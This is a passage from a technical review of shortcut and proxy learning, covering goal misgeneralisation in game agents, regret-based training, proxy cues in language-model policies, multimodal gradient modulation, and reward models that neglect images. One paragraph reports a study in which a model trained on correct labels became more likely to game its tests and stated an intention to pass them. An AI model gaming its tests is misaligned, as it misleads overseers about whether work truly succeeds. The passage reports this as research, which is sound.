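The researchers tested only five values of p (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5), so the true thresholds could be well below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. With 24,576 training prompts, those three shares are about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 counterexamples.

High reward on the proxy-only prompts doesn't prove that the policy learned the intended feature. All of these prompts call for negative text, and so do the prompts with neither feature. A policy that always writes negative text is right on (1 + p)/2 of the training prompts, while one that follows the proxy is right on 1 − p. Always writing negative text does better once p exceeds one third. At p = 0.5, it is right on 75% of prompts, compared with 50% for following the proxy. The policy apparently learned to always write negative text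 in the task with the spaces, where reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues also suggest that the policy learned to act as if the intended feature were never present.

Prompts with only the intended feature never appeared in training. More counterexamples improved the policy on these prompts too in the rating task, but not in most tasks with hard intended features. In those tasks, the policy had learned that positive text earned no reward when only the proxy was present, but it hadn't learned that the intended feature alone was enough for positive text to be rewarded.

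The evidence is limited to small models, mainly the smallest GPT-2, though GPT-2-large and a second task about toxic text gave similar results. Each experiment had only one proxy, usually a short prefix. The researchers also discarded runs in which the policy failed on prompts with neither feature, because training hadn't produced a good policy. That is reasonable for studying successful policies, but it means the results don't show how often training failed to produce a policy that could do even the basic task.

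### Agents that ran past the coin

Video games let experimenters control when the proxy and the goal coincide. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. After 200 million training steps on 100,000 levels, the agent could dodge enemies and obstacles and reliably reach the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

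Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of them, greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share helped more. Even without such levels, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it hadn't ignored the coin completely. In their work on goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere.

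In a similar maze experiment, the goal was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. The agent went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then let the cheese appear within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner, so these levels provide weaker evidence against the proxy than levels with distant cheese would.

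Other agents learned to fetch a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Either choice was consistent with the training data. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect every key, although half were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such proxies partly because they offer more frequent feedback than the real goal.

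The CoinRun agent has two parts: an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the end of the level, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. So in a single training run, the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned a different proxy, moving right.

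An agent that exploits a faulty reward function scores highly on that function, but when the coin is moved, the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward it was trained with.

Earlier training can affect which feature an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them on one goal and then another. They then tested which object the agents chose from a pair. A single score for each object predicted the choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, much as the ratings in the Redwood scaffold study did for text features. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of the gem experiment, so which feature matters more probably depends on the particular objects and networks.

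Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some of their preference for features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent that learns to fetch a red cross and then a black cross may learn little about black. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, since the shared feature already accounts for the reward. Developers also train language models in stages, and the same could happen there, but this experiment used only small maze agents.

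### Making the rare levels common

To randomise the coin's location, someone has to know that it is a proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training methods that automatically look for levels that reveal the difference between the proxy and the true goal. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fall more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Let α and β be the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment, and scale returns between 0 and 1.

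In practice, training finds only an approximately optimal policy, with an average return within some ε of the best possible. The paper's first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy and falls short of the best deployment return by more than βC. This is possible because a policy that fails only on distinguishing levels loses at most α on average in training. For example, if 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01, β = 0.9) and C is 0.5, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a policy.

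The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the policy's return. An adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and training tries to minimise that regret. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of those levels.

The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best possible score on this objective is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also averages at most ε regret on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. The bound is looser if the policy can't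 see the whole level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games. Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, policies followed the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in a corner maze and in a version of keys and chests. In the third game, where a dish usually marked the cheese, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods, which trained repeatedly on a stored collection of high-regret levels, all succeeded at 1% in the corner maze. The best of these methods also made edited copies of the stored levels and used an exact calculation of the best possible return. It was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

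When the methods don't calculate a level's best possible return exactly, they estimate it from the highest return seen so far on that level. This worked badly in the keys and chests game, because agents rarely got a high return on distinguishing levels by chance. The estimated regret on those levels was therefore too low, and the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. When there were no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if its edits could create them.

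The method doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy, but it assumes that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. The company couldn't rely on this if its reward came from a judge whose scores depend on tone. Confident wrong answers would score well, so their estimated regret would be low and the adversary would pass over the cases that are most important to find.

### Language-model policies with billions of parameters

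Researchers have shown that language-model policies with up to 7 billion parameters can learn a proxy from correct rewards, mostly in short experiments with planted features. Nobody appears to have repeated Cruz and colleagues' comparison of extractability and counterexample share at that size. There is no comparable controlled evidence for the much larger models that leading companies deploy.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems using web search and a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a web-index reference. The researchers then tested the policy on grade-school maths problems, where searching is pointless, with and without the tag. Its search-call rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without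 it. Before training, the tag had almost no effect on searching. Accuracy was almost the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so a developer who checked only the answers would barely notice the change.

When Yang and colleagues weakened the correlation, they used a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer. On harder maths problems, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points when it always accompanied factual questions, by 11.7 points when 80% of the examples with the cue were factual, and not at all when 70% were. This suggests that the effect disappears somewhere between 20% and 30% counterexamples, but each condition had only one run of 30 training steps.

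Programming cues attached to the maths problems did not cause needless Python calls. The policy had improved greatly on the factual questions but hardly at all on the maths, so there may have been little successful tool use for the cue to become associated with. When the researchers attached the programming cues to factual questions instead, searching rose by at most 3.5 points. To have much effect, a cue therefore seems to need to be related in meaning to a tool that the policy is learning to use well. Penalising each search or Python call that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the effect of the search cues.

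Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to find a point in a plot from a description, such as the lowest point, and read off its coordinate. With images alone, 30 steps of training raised accuracy on new, denser plots by 32.3 percentage points. When the training prompts also included a caption from which the model could work out the answer more easily, accuracy on the training task still reached 97% to 99%. But the model learned much less of the visual skill, and its accuracy on the new plots without captions rose by only 12.0 points.

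Part of the explanation may be the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, they provide no information about how to be right more often. For a group of five answers, each with probability q of being right, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − q⁵ − (1 − q)⁵.

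This is 94% when q is 0.5 and 14% when q is 0.97. A caption that makes the answers easy therefore quickly removes most of the signal for learning to read the plot. But high reward doesn't always stop learning. With images alone, the reward passed 0.97 by step 13, yet the policy kept improving on denser plots until step 75.

Including training tasks that required the image also helped. Accuracy on the dense plots did not change after training on ordinary visual questions alone, but it rose by 27.5 points when a third of the training prompts were plot tasks and by 33.0 points when all of them were.

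Policies can also improve on ordinary visual benchmarks without learning from the images. Ye and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with every image replaced by a grey canvas. When tested with the real images, it improved 78% as much as it did after training with real images. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) found that trained policies often reached the correct answer without the image, by inventing values for what it might show or exploiting the wording of the question.

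*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences or ratings, on tasks including maths and answering questions about documents. Models often, but not always, did worse when the planted proxy was present in 90% of the data instead of 10%, and no training method was best throughout.

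Training on correct outcomes can also leave the reasoning behind them unchecked. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues generated answers under one prompt and trained a model on them under another. The model became more likely to game its tests, even though all the outcome labels in training were correct. In 32% of the reasoning traces, the model had stated an intention to pass the tests. The experiment used imitation training without a reward, but rewarding a final answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

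## Multimodal networks and gradient modulation

Vision-language policies can improve on visual benchmarks even when every training image is blank grey, so high reward doesn't always require the images. Researchers had already studied this kind of neglect in smaller networks that classify videos from pictures and sound. Each channel has its own encoder, a subnetwork that turns one kind of input into features, so experimenters can measure one channel or slow its training without touching the other. The data are usually natural, with no planted features. The comparison with a proxy is imperfect because both channels can be legitimate evidence, as an actor's face and voice are for emotion. A network that neglects one of them becomes less accurate, but it hasn't learned a rule its designers would call wrong.

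### Joint networks that lost to a single channel

A network that receives pictures and sound often does worse than one that receives only pictures, even though it could match the pictures-only network by setting its weights on the sound features to zero. *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2019) reports this result on Kinetics, a set of about 260,000 videos showing 400 human actions. A network that saw only the pictures named the right action in 72.6% of videos. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, adding optical flow (the motion between frames) lowered it to 71.3%, and adding both lowered it to 70.0%.

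Wang and colleagues blame overfitting. The network that used both pictures and sound made fewer errors than the picture-only network on the training videos, but more on new ones. Overfitting was worst for sound, and a sound-only network scored just 19.7% on new videos.

Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, adds a separate loss for each channel to the joint loss and weights each loss in proportion to G/O². G is how far the loss on held-out videos fell during a stretch of training, and O is how much the gap between held-out and training loss grew. For example, a channel that lowers the held-out loss by 0.4 while widening the gap by 0.2 gets a value of 10, and one that lowers it by 0.1 while widening the gap by 0.4 gets about 0.6. With pictures and sound, the method reached 74.7%, or 75.8% when the researchers recalculated the weights during training.

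The successful remedy gave the picture loss a weight of 0.63, the joint loss 0.36 and the sound loss 0.01, so it added almost no extra training on sound, the weaker channel. Equal weights should have helped a neglected channel more, but they scored 70.8%, slightly below ordinary joint training. The Kinetics result is therefore poor evidence that joint networks neglect the harder channel. It seems more likely that the network learned too much from a channel that generalised badly.

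Joint training can also work much better than training on either modality alone. On mini-AudioSet, a collection of sound events, the joint network had a mean average precision (a measure of how well it ranks the right labels) of 36.5, against 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for pictures alone.

### Measuring reliance on each channel

A joint network can beat both single-channel networks and still use one of its channels badly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of neglect. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured it more directly. Their networks have one branch per channel. The branches exchange information at several layers, each makes its own prediction, and the network averages the two. After training, the researchers replace the information that one branch receives from the other with its average over the training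 set. If the branch's accuracy is A before this change and A′ after it, the conditional utilisation rate of the other channel is

(A − A′) / A.

For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 30%, the rate is 0.625. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour, so the colour branch depended on the depth information, while the depth branch lost almost no accuracy without the colour information.

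A rate near zero could mean that the network neglected colour, or that colour had little to add once depth was known. The accuracy figures don't show which is right. Joint networks scored 79.8% on average, compared with 77.6% for the best single channel. A training method designed to balance the channels raised the joint average only to 80.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. But much of the imbalance remained under that method, with the average difference between the two rates falling only from about 0.4 to 0.3.

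Wu and colleagues then gave both branches copies of the same input and trained many networks with different starting weights and learning rates. The difference between the two utilization rates was spread symmetrically around zero, so about half the networks relied more on each copy. When the two inputs differed, the networks consistently relied more on the same one. This fits the competition theorem, in which the starting weights can determine which of two sufficient channels a network learns. Uneven use isn't necessarily a fault, because a network loses no information by ignoring a duplicate input.

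One of their datasets does contain a proxy. Each example pairs a grey image of a digit with a coloured one, and the colour predicts the digit well in training but poorly at test time. A network given only the grey image scored 99.1%, while the joint network scored 45.3%. The balancing method tracks how fast the network learns from each channel and, when one falls behind, trains mainly on that one for several steps. This raised accuracy to 91.0%. The grey branch of the balanced network scored 99.2% alone, so the network had learned the digits but lost eight points by averaging in a branch that followed colour. Balanced learning doesn't ensure that the output follows the right channel when the two disagree.

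Wu and colleagues also found that a stronger L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, made networks rely more heavily on one channel. This may be because dropping a channel is an easy way to reduce the weights.

### Gradient modulation, one update at a time

*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposes the best-known remedy. Its main example is CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 short clips in which actors express six emotions. A network using sound alone scored 52.5%, one using pictures alone scored 41.9%, and the joint network scored 51.7%. The joint network's 0.8-point shortfall against sound alone is about six of the 744 test clips, so it shows little by itself.

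Their evidence from VGGSound, a much larger collection of videos sorted by the sounds in them, is stronger. The joint network reached 49.1% accuracy there, against 44.3% for a network trained on sound alone and 31.0% for one trained on pictures alone. But when the researchers froze the joint network's encoders and fitted a new classifier to each, both did worse than encoders trained alone, and the gap was larger for the picture encoder.

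Peng and colleagues explain this with an argument close to gradient starvation. The joint network adds up a score from each channel:

f = W_a φ_a + W_v φ_v + b,

where φ_a and φ_v are the sound and picture features, W_a and W_v are the weights on them, and b is a constant for each class. The gradient that reaches either encoder contains the same factor, the error of the combined prediction. Once sound gives the right answer, that error is small, so the picture encoder learns little even if its own features are still poor.

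Their method slows the encoder that is ahead. Each update has four steps.

1. For every clip in the batch, calculate the probability that each channel would give to the correct class by itself, using softmax(W_u φ_u + b/2) for channel u.
2. Add up these probabilities for each channel and divide one sum by the other. The result is the discrepancy ratio ρ. If sound has a ratio of 2, pictures have a ratio of 1/2.
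3. Give each channel a coefficient k, equal to 1 − tanh(αρ) if its ratio is above 1, and to 1 otherwise. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the modulation.
4. Move each encoder's weights by −η(kg + h), where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient and h is random noise.

Suppose sound gives the correct emotion an average probability of 0.6 and pictures give it 0.3. The ratio for sound is 2, and with α = 0.5 its coefficient is 1 − tanh(1), or about 0.24. At a learning rate of 0.001, the sound encoder updates as if its learning rate were 0.00024, while the picture encoder keeps the full 0.001. The method helps the picture encoder without directly enlarging its gradient. Sound takes longer to reduce the joint error, so the picture encoder gets a useful training signal for more steps.

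The coefficient is a coarse control. With the same α, it drops from 1 to 0.54 as soon as a channel is even slightly ahead. At a ratio of 4, it is about 0.04, and the leading encoder nearly stops learning.

Gradient descent on small batches is noisy, and this noise seems to help networks generalise. Multiplying a gradient by 0.24 cuts the variance of its noise to about 6% of the original. Peng and colleagues therefore add random noise with the same covariance as the original gradient noise, which brings the total variance to k² + 1 times the original, where k is the multiplier. The total is 1.06 times the original for the slowed sound encoder and twice the original for the picture encoder, which had lost no noise, so the method does more than restore what the modulation removed.

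### How much of the gain came from the noise

The full method raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.9% on CREMA-D and from 49.1% to 50.6% on VGGSound. Peng and colleagues also tested the method's two parts separately and ran some of the comparisons on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of actions that people can both see and hear.

| Training method | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 51.7% | 59.8% | 49.1% |
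| Modulation without added noise | 59.0% | 61.1% | – |
| Added noise without modulation | 60.2% | – | 50.3% |
| Both | 61.9% | 62.3% | 50.6% |

Noise alone produced more than 80% of the full gain on CREMA-D and about 80% on VGGSound, although it treats both channels alike, regardless of which one is behind. The improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that imbalance was the problem. CREMA-D has only 6,698 training clips, so a network may overfit them, and almost any good regulariser might have helped.

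This doesn't rule out imbalance. Modulation without noise gained 7.3 points on CREMA-D, and a smaller learning rate can't easily explain that, since lowering the rate for the whole network reduced accuracy slightly. Noise might also help the slower encoder in particular. Training with noise alone and then testing each encoder separately would show whether it does. Both encoders improved on VGGSound, the visual one more than the audio one, but those measurements come from the full method, so they can't be used to separate the effects of modulation and noise.

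With Adam, the full method gained 4.9 points on CREMA-D, about half as much as with ordinary gradient descent. Because Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, first multiplying every gradient by a constant 0.24 barely changes the update. Only the noise and changes in the coefficient would then have much effect. To slow a channel reliably, the developer would have to scale the update after Adam computes it.

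### Rival accounts of what goes wrong

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *PMR*, argue that changing the size of the gradients isn't enough. Enlarging the slower channel's gradients on CREMA-D raised accuracy only a little. They then compared the direction in which the joint loss moved each encoder with the direction in which a loss on that channel alone would have moved it. The angle between the two grew sharply during training but stayed below 90 degrees. The joint loss was still moving each encoder in a partly useful direction, but a larger step couldn't correct that direction.

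Their method gives the slower channel a target that doesn't depend on the other one. For each class, it averages the channel's features into a "prototype". A loss pulls each example's features towards the prototype of its own class and away from the others. Early in training, a second term keeps the faster channel from becoming confident too soon. Accuracy on CREMA-D rose from 53.2% to 61.1%, compared with 57.7% for gradient modulation.

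In these experiments, accuracy was 58.0% with pictures alone and 54.4% with sound alone, so the joint network had neglected the channel that was more useful by itself. Zhang, Latham and Saxe call this superficial modality preference. However, Fan and colleagues also found that switching the ordinary joint network to Adam raised its accuracy to 59.8%, most of the gain from their method. Peng and colleagues had found that the same switch lowered accuracy by two points.

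A third account addresses something that imbalance alone doesn't explain: even the stronger channel does worse inside a joint network than when trained alone. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, attribute this to the fusion module, the part of the network that combines the channels. They prove that, if the second channel favours the correct class, the gradient reaching the first encoder is smaller than it would be in a single-channel network. Suppose there are two classes and one channel gives the right answer a margin of 2. If that channel were trained alone, its gradient weight would be 0.12. If the other channel adds a margin of 3, the weight falls to 0.007, about 18 times smaller. Each channel can weaken the other's training signal in this way.

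The proof depends on the second channel favouring the correct class. If it favours the wrong class by 3, the combined margin is −1 and the first channel's gradient weight rises to 0.73, as happens with counterexamples in gradient starvation. The cause is also less specific to fusion than the paper suggests, since any two features that share a loss affect each other in this way.

Wei and colleagues prevent a joint network from neglecting one channel by training each encoder only on its own channel's loss, and the fusion module only on the joint loss. Their CREMA-D results include perhaps the clearest case of neglect on natural data. A network trained on pictures alone scored 68.2%, but the picture branch of an ordinary joint network scored 36.7%, and the joint network as a whole scored 65.1%. Gradient modulation raised the picture branch only to 40.1% and lowered the sound branch from 59.6%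 to 57.8%. With Wei and colleagues' method, the picture branch reached 69.1% and the sound branch 63.1%, slightly better than separately trained networks, and the whole network reached 77.5%.

A version that still let the joint loss train the encoders reached 74.2%. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the separate losses, and a smaller part from blocking the joint gradient. The full method is nearly the same as training two networks separately and learning how to combine their outputs. It worked best in this comparison, which suggests that the encoders gained little from learning together.

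Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, do nearly the opposite of gradient modulation. They measure how much worse the network predicts the correct label when a channel is missing, and multiply this by an estimate of how much the channel could still improve. The channel with the higher product gets the larger gradient increase. This isn't always the more accurate channel, because a nearly perfect channel has little room to improve. Their method reached 79.3% accuracy on CREMA-D, compared with 58.8% for ordinary joint training.

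This shows that a method can succeed without holding back the leading channel, but it's hard to say how much the larger gradients contributed. The method multiplies each channel's gradient by one plus that channel's coefficient, and the coefficients add up to one. With two channels and coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, the multipliers are 1.7 and 1.3, a fairly small difference. The method also compresses the features and gives each channel its own loss, as Wei and colleagues do.

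### Comparisons on more equal terms

All these methods beat joint training in their own papers, but most comparisons come from researchers who are proposing a new method. *AIM* (2025), for example, reports that every balancing method it tested beat ordinary joint training and that its own method did best, with a gain of 13.85 points on CREMA-D.

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, ran 17 methods on seven datasets with the same networks, optimisers and learning rates for each dataset. Almost all beat ordinary joint training, but some gains were much smaller than in the original papers. Gradient modulation improved accuracy from 65.5% to 67.8% on CREMA-D and from 48.1% to 48.3% on VGGSound. The results for CREMA-D differ greatly between studies:

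| Study | Sound alone | Pictures alone | Ordinary joint training | With gradient modulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 52.5% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 61.9% |
| Fan and colleagues | 54.4% | 58.0% | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| Xu, Kou and colleagues | 57.3% | 62.2% | 58.8% | 64.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | 62.2% | 68.2% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| *BalanceBenchmark* | 59.4% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 67.8% |

The accuracy of ordinary joint training varies by almost 14 points across these studies, more than gradient modulation gained in any of them. The gain was largest where this baseline was weakest and smallest where it was strongest. Using pictures alone, Wei and colleagues scored 26 points higher than Peng and colleagues, although both used one frame per clip and the same type of network. Poor training of the baseline therefore probably explains some of what the earlier papers attributed to imbalance.

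In the benchmark, joint training beat the best single channel on six of the seven datasets. The exception was CMU-MOSEI, which combines text, sound and video of people expressing opinions. Text alone scored 80.6%, joint training scored 79.0%, and only three of the 16 methods tested there beat text alone.

MMPareto, which adds a loss for each channel, scored highest on CREMA-D, at 80.0%. On VGGSound, the best method trained each encoder to imitate a network trained on that channel alone. Both methods give each channel a training signal that doesn't shrink as the other channel learns. These results fit the gains that Wei and colleagues got from separate losses, and suggest that supervising each channel separately matters more than adjusting the size of its gradients.

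The benchmark also tested how evenly the channels should contribute. Accuracy rose as their contributions became more equal, then leveled off. At the most equal setting it was lower, and could fall below that of ordinary joint training. Xu, Cui and colleagues explain that channels contain different amounts of information, so forcing equal contributions can make a network undervalue the more informative one.

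Sharing settings across methods can still favor some of them, because a learning rate that suits one method may not suit another, and each method also has its own parameters, such as α. *MILES* (2025) comes closer to equal tuning. It compared its learning-rate scheduler with seven other methods, used random search to find good settings in every experiment, and chose each method's best network on validation data. Later comparisons can be less careful, even on a common benchmark. *GeoBalance* (2026) follows the data splits and network types of *BalanceBenchmark*, but starts from encoders already trained on single channels. Comparing it with methods that start from scratch would attribute some of the benefit of that extra training to balancing.

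### Different channels for different tasks

A single network may have several tasks that each need a different channel. In *MOSAIC*, Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses video, sound and text from everyday Japanese conversations to identify the speaking style, the activity, the place and the relationship between the speakers. Video was the best single channel for recognising the place, and sound was best for style. An earlier model that combined all three channels did worse than video alone on place and activity.

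Their model reserves some of its parameters for each channel. The training procedure removes channels from the validation examples in every combination to measure how much video contributes to each task. It then gives tasks that depend heavily on video more weight in the video parameters' loss. Without this weighting, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.657 to 0.601. The fall was largest for activity, from 0.441 to 0.348. Each result comes from one training run on one dataset, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

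This again sends more training signal to the channel that already helps most, the reverse of gradient modulation. Either approach can make sense. A channel that contributes little needs more training signal if another channel has used it up, but if the channel is irrelevant to the task, training it harder mostly teaches the network noise. A low contribution alone doesn't show which explanation is right. One check is to train a network on that channel alone, as Wei and colleagues did with pictures, though a good score doesn't show that the channel adds anything beyond what the other provides.

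Most of this evidence comes from small networks. Xu, Cui and colleagues note that researchers have also seen text and images compete in Chameleon, a large model that processes both in shared layers, but that balancing methods are still limited to traditional networks and fairly small datasets. The grey-canvas experiments used a much larger model, but they don't show when in training a model stops using the images, or whether modulation would prevent it.

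### What a learned judge would need

Gradient modulation requires channels with separate parameters and some reason to think the slower channel is worth learning. The company's judge of answers meets neither requirement by default.

Tone and content pass through the same layers of the language model, so there is no separate tone encoder to slow down. The score also doesn't split into a part from tone and a part from correctness, so the company couldn't calculate the discrepancy ratio. The prototype method needs separate features for each channel too. A reward model that scores images together with text comes closer to meeting this requirement if it has a separate encoder for each input.

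The company could create separate channels for content and tone, with one encoder reading the answer rewritten in a neutral tone and another reading the original with its factual content masked. But if the neutral rewrites are reliable, the company could train the judge on those alone. Keeping both channels makes sense only if tone should affect the score, for example because a hedged wrong answer is better than a confident wrong one.

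Measuring reliance is much easier than modulating it. Wu and colleagues had to intervene inside the network to get their utilisation rates, but a developer can estimate something similar for a judge, without separate parameters, by changing an answer's tone but not its content and recording how the score changes.

Even with separate channels, the method could favour the wrong one, because it slows whichever channel predicts the labels better, regardless of which one the designers want the network to use. Suppose the judge labels answers good or bad, correctness predicts the labels almost perfectly, and tone doesn't predict them at all. Correctness gives the right label a probability close to 1, and tone gives it 0.5. The ratio is about 2, so with α = 0.5 the correctness encoder gets the coefficient of 0.24 from the worked example. The method would cut the learning rate for the intended signal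 by about three quarters to favour a channel that is useless for predicting the labels.

If tone is instead ahead of correctness, the method would push training in the direction the company wants. But the company would have to know that tone was ahead, and that the slower channel carried correctness rather than, say, the annotators' mistakes. Video researchers can usually assume that both channels are useful, because people recognise emotions from both faces and voices.

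The company would also struggle to choose α. Peng and colleagues chose it by accuracy on validation data, which works if neglecting a channel lowers that accuracy. A judge that follows tone scores 99% on the company's ordinary validation data, so tuning on those data could favour a value of α that leaves the judge relying on tone. In the coloured-digit experiment, Wu and colleagues selected their networks on images in which colour was already unreliable. The company's equivalent would be a validation set with many confident wrong answers and hesitant correct ones. If it had such answers, it could also add some to the training data as counterexamples, which wouldn't require separate channels.

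## Reward models trained on preferences

Reward models usually learn from annotators' choices between two answers through the Bradley–Terry model, which converts scores into probabilities: if one answer's score leads by m, annotators prefer it with probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), so a lead of 2 means an 88% chance. Training minimises

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where r is the score, x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. This is the logistic loss again.

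Training depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a pair in which both answers sound equally confident does not directly train the model to reward or penalise confidence. A pair in which the preferred answer is the hesitant one is a counterexample to the rule that confident answers are better. Both answers also share a prompt, so a model may learn to rank them without using the prompt.

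### Reward models that barely used the image

Checking an answer against an image is harder than noticing how it is worded. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge answers to questions about images. Each reward model started from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and was trained on one of three public datasets. In VLFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4V supplied the preferences. In POVID, each rejected answer is a good answer with invented details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers.

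| Training data | Accuracy on VLFeedback | Accuracy on POVID | Accuracy on RLHF-V | Own test set, image removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% | 82.5% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% | 98.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% | 84.3% |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID's test set but did slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V.

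Removing the image at test time lowered scores by only 2.8 points on familiar data. Reward models trained and tested without images scored just 1.2 points below the ordinary ones. The text alone was therefore almost enough to predict these labels. In POVID, the invented details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could recognise the rejected answer by its irrelevant description. Answer length explains little of this, because the text-only models stayed accurate on test sets where preferred and rejected answers were equally long.

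In POVID, the proxy and the intended signal are almost fully confounded, and a text-only model got about two of the 400 test pairs wrong. The labels are correct by construction, because the rejected answers contain invented details, which do make them worse. Ignoring the image is therefore learner bias rather than label bias, although the data gave the learner very little reason to use the image.

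### Whether the failing pairs are simply harder

To measure the damage, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only reward model on the same data and split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs this model ranked correctly and the pairs it got wrong. The ordinary reward model, which also received the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group than on the first, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points.

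Some gap would appear even if no shortcut existed. Every model does badly on ambiguous or badly labelled pairs, so these would be concentrated in the second group. Two models with the same starting weights and training pairs will also make many of the same mistakes.

Three further results bear on this, but none is decisive. The two models' scores were correlated on unfamiliar data, which could reflect either a shared shortcut or shared difficulty. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 training instructions to 3,000 lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data only from 79.3% to 78.8%, so a lack of data isn't the main problem. Giving the models a more detailed view of each image left accuracy on familiar data unchanged and generally raised it on unfamiliar data, except for models trained on VLFeedback. This fits the idea that models underuse visual features because they are hard to extract, but raising the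 maximum number of image patches from 6 to 12 hardly reduced the gap.

A model should rank about half of the pairs correctly if they are merely hard, so accuracy well below 50% would suggest that a cue is misleading it. Suppose, for illustration, that the text-only model ranks 60% of the unfamiliar pairs correctly. An overall accuracy of 68.1% and a gap of 39.5 points would then mean that the model being tested scores 83.9% on those pairs and 44.4% on the rest. Even that 44.4% wouldn't establish that a cue is misleading the model, because selecting pairs that a similar model got wrong can by itself push accuracy below 50%.

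A change in training narrowed the gap on every unfamiliar test, using the same images and labels. This is the best evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because it shows that the model could learn to rank at least some of the failing pairs correctly. Difficulty may still explain part of the remaining gap. Having people, or an unrelated model of similar accuracy, rank both groups would help separate the two explanations.

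### Reweighting the pairs that text can't settle

The remedy trains two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. Each pair's loss in the main model is multiplied by

w = L_text / (L_text + L_main),

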